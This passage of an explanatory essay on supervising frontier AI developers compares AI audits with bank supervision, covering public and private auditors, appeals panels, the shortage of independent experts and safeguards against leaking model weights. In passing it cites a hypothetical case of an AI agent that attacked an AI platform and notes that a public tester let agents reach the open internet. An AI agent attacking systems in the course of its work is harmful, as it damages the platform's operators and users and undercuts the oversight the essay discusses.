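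Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that use a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and how well it protects its secrets, and run tests that only require querying the model. Regulators might need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Public money and industry fees would fund both public and private auditors.

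The study shows how existing systems divide the work but does not show which division produces the best audits. Its inference that a system works well when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's risks is plausible, but the study did not measure this. Public testers can also make serious mistakes, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it let agents reach the open internet.

Still, the proposal makes more sense than the arrangement in Illinois, where the private auditor can read in full a document that the state may see only with redactions. A supervisor with its own access could check an auditor's work by drawing a second sample from the same logs. It could also assign the auditors, so that a company could not replace a strict one with a more lenient one. The government would then depend less on private auditors' independence, but developers would have more reason to worry about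 political misuse.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks and frontier AI developers can both harm people who never agreed to take the risk, and both know much more about their own operations than outsiders do. Most of the evidence about those operations is in internal records, and conditions change too quickly for an annual report to stay current.

The OCC alone supervised 1,040 institutions in 2024, while only about ten companies received the European Commission's questions on AI security. An AI supervisor could not compare one developer with hundreds of similar ones, as bank examiners can. If ten AI developers appealed as rarely as the OCC's banks did, an appeal panel would hear roughly one case a decade, too few to build up much precedent. The panel would also struggle to publish anonymous decisions. Golden told Hill that he sometimes had to remove so much from a summary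 to protect a bank's identity that it no longer fully described the case. A summary about an agent that attacked an AI platform would identify the developer immediately.

The shortage of experts would affect appeals as well as supervision. The FDIC could fill its appeals panel with people who had decades of experience examining banks, but nearly everyone with comparable knowledge of frontier AI has worked for a developer, owns shares in one or may want a job at one.

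Bank examiners can also draw on manuals, a common rating system and a long record of failures, including that of Nano Banc of California, which regulators closed in September 2026. After each failure, examiners can check whether the bank's earlier ratings had reflected its problems. Nobody has examined AI developers for long enough to know which weaknesses in a safety programme lead to disaster, and the phrase "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" would mean very little for a training run.

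Leaks also have different consequences. A bank may lose depositors if its examination report becomes public, but whoever steals a model's weights can run the model, and the theft can't be undone. Banks usually have to comply while their appeals are pending, although the OCC can make an exception, generally where complying would cause irreparable harm. An AI law should make that exception the default when a supervisor demands to copy weights and take them off the premises. The supervisor could read the training transcripts at the developer's offices on the first day, but the weights would stay where they were until an independent panel had ruled.
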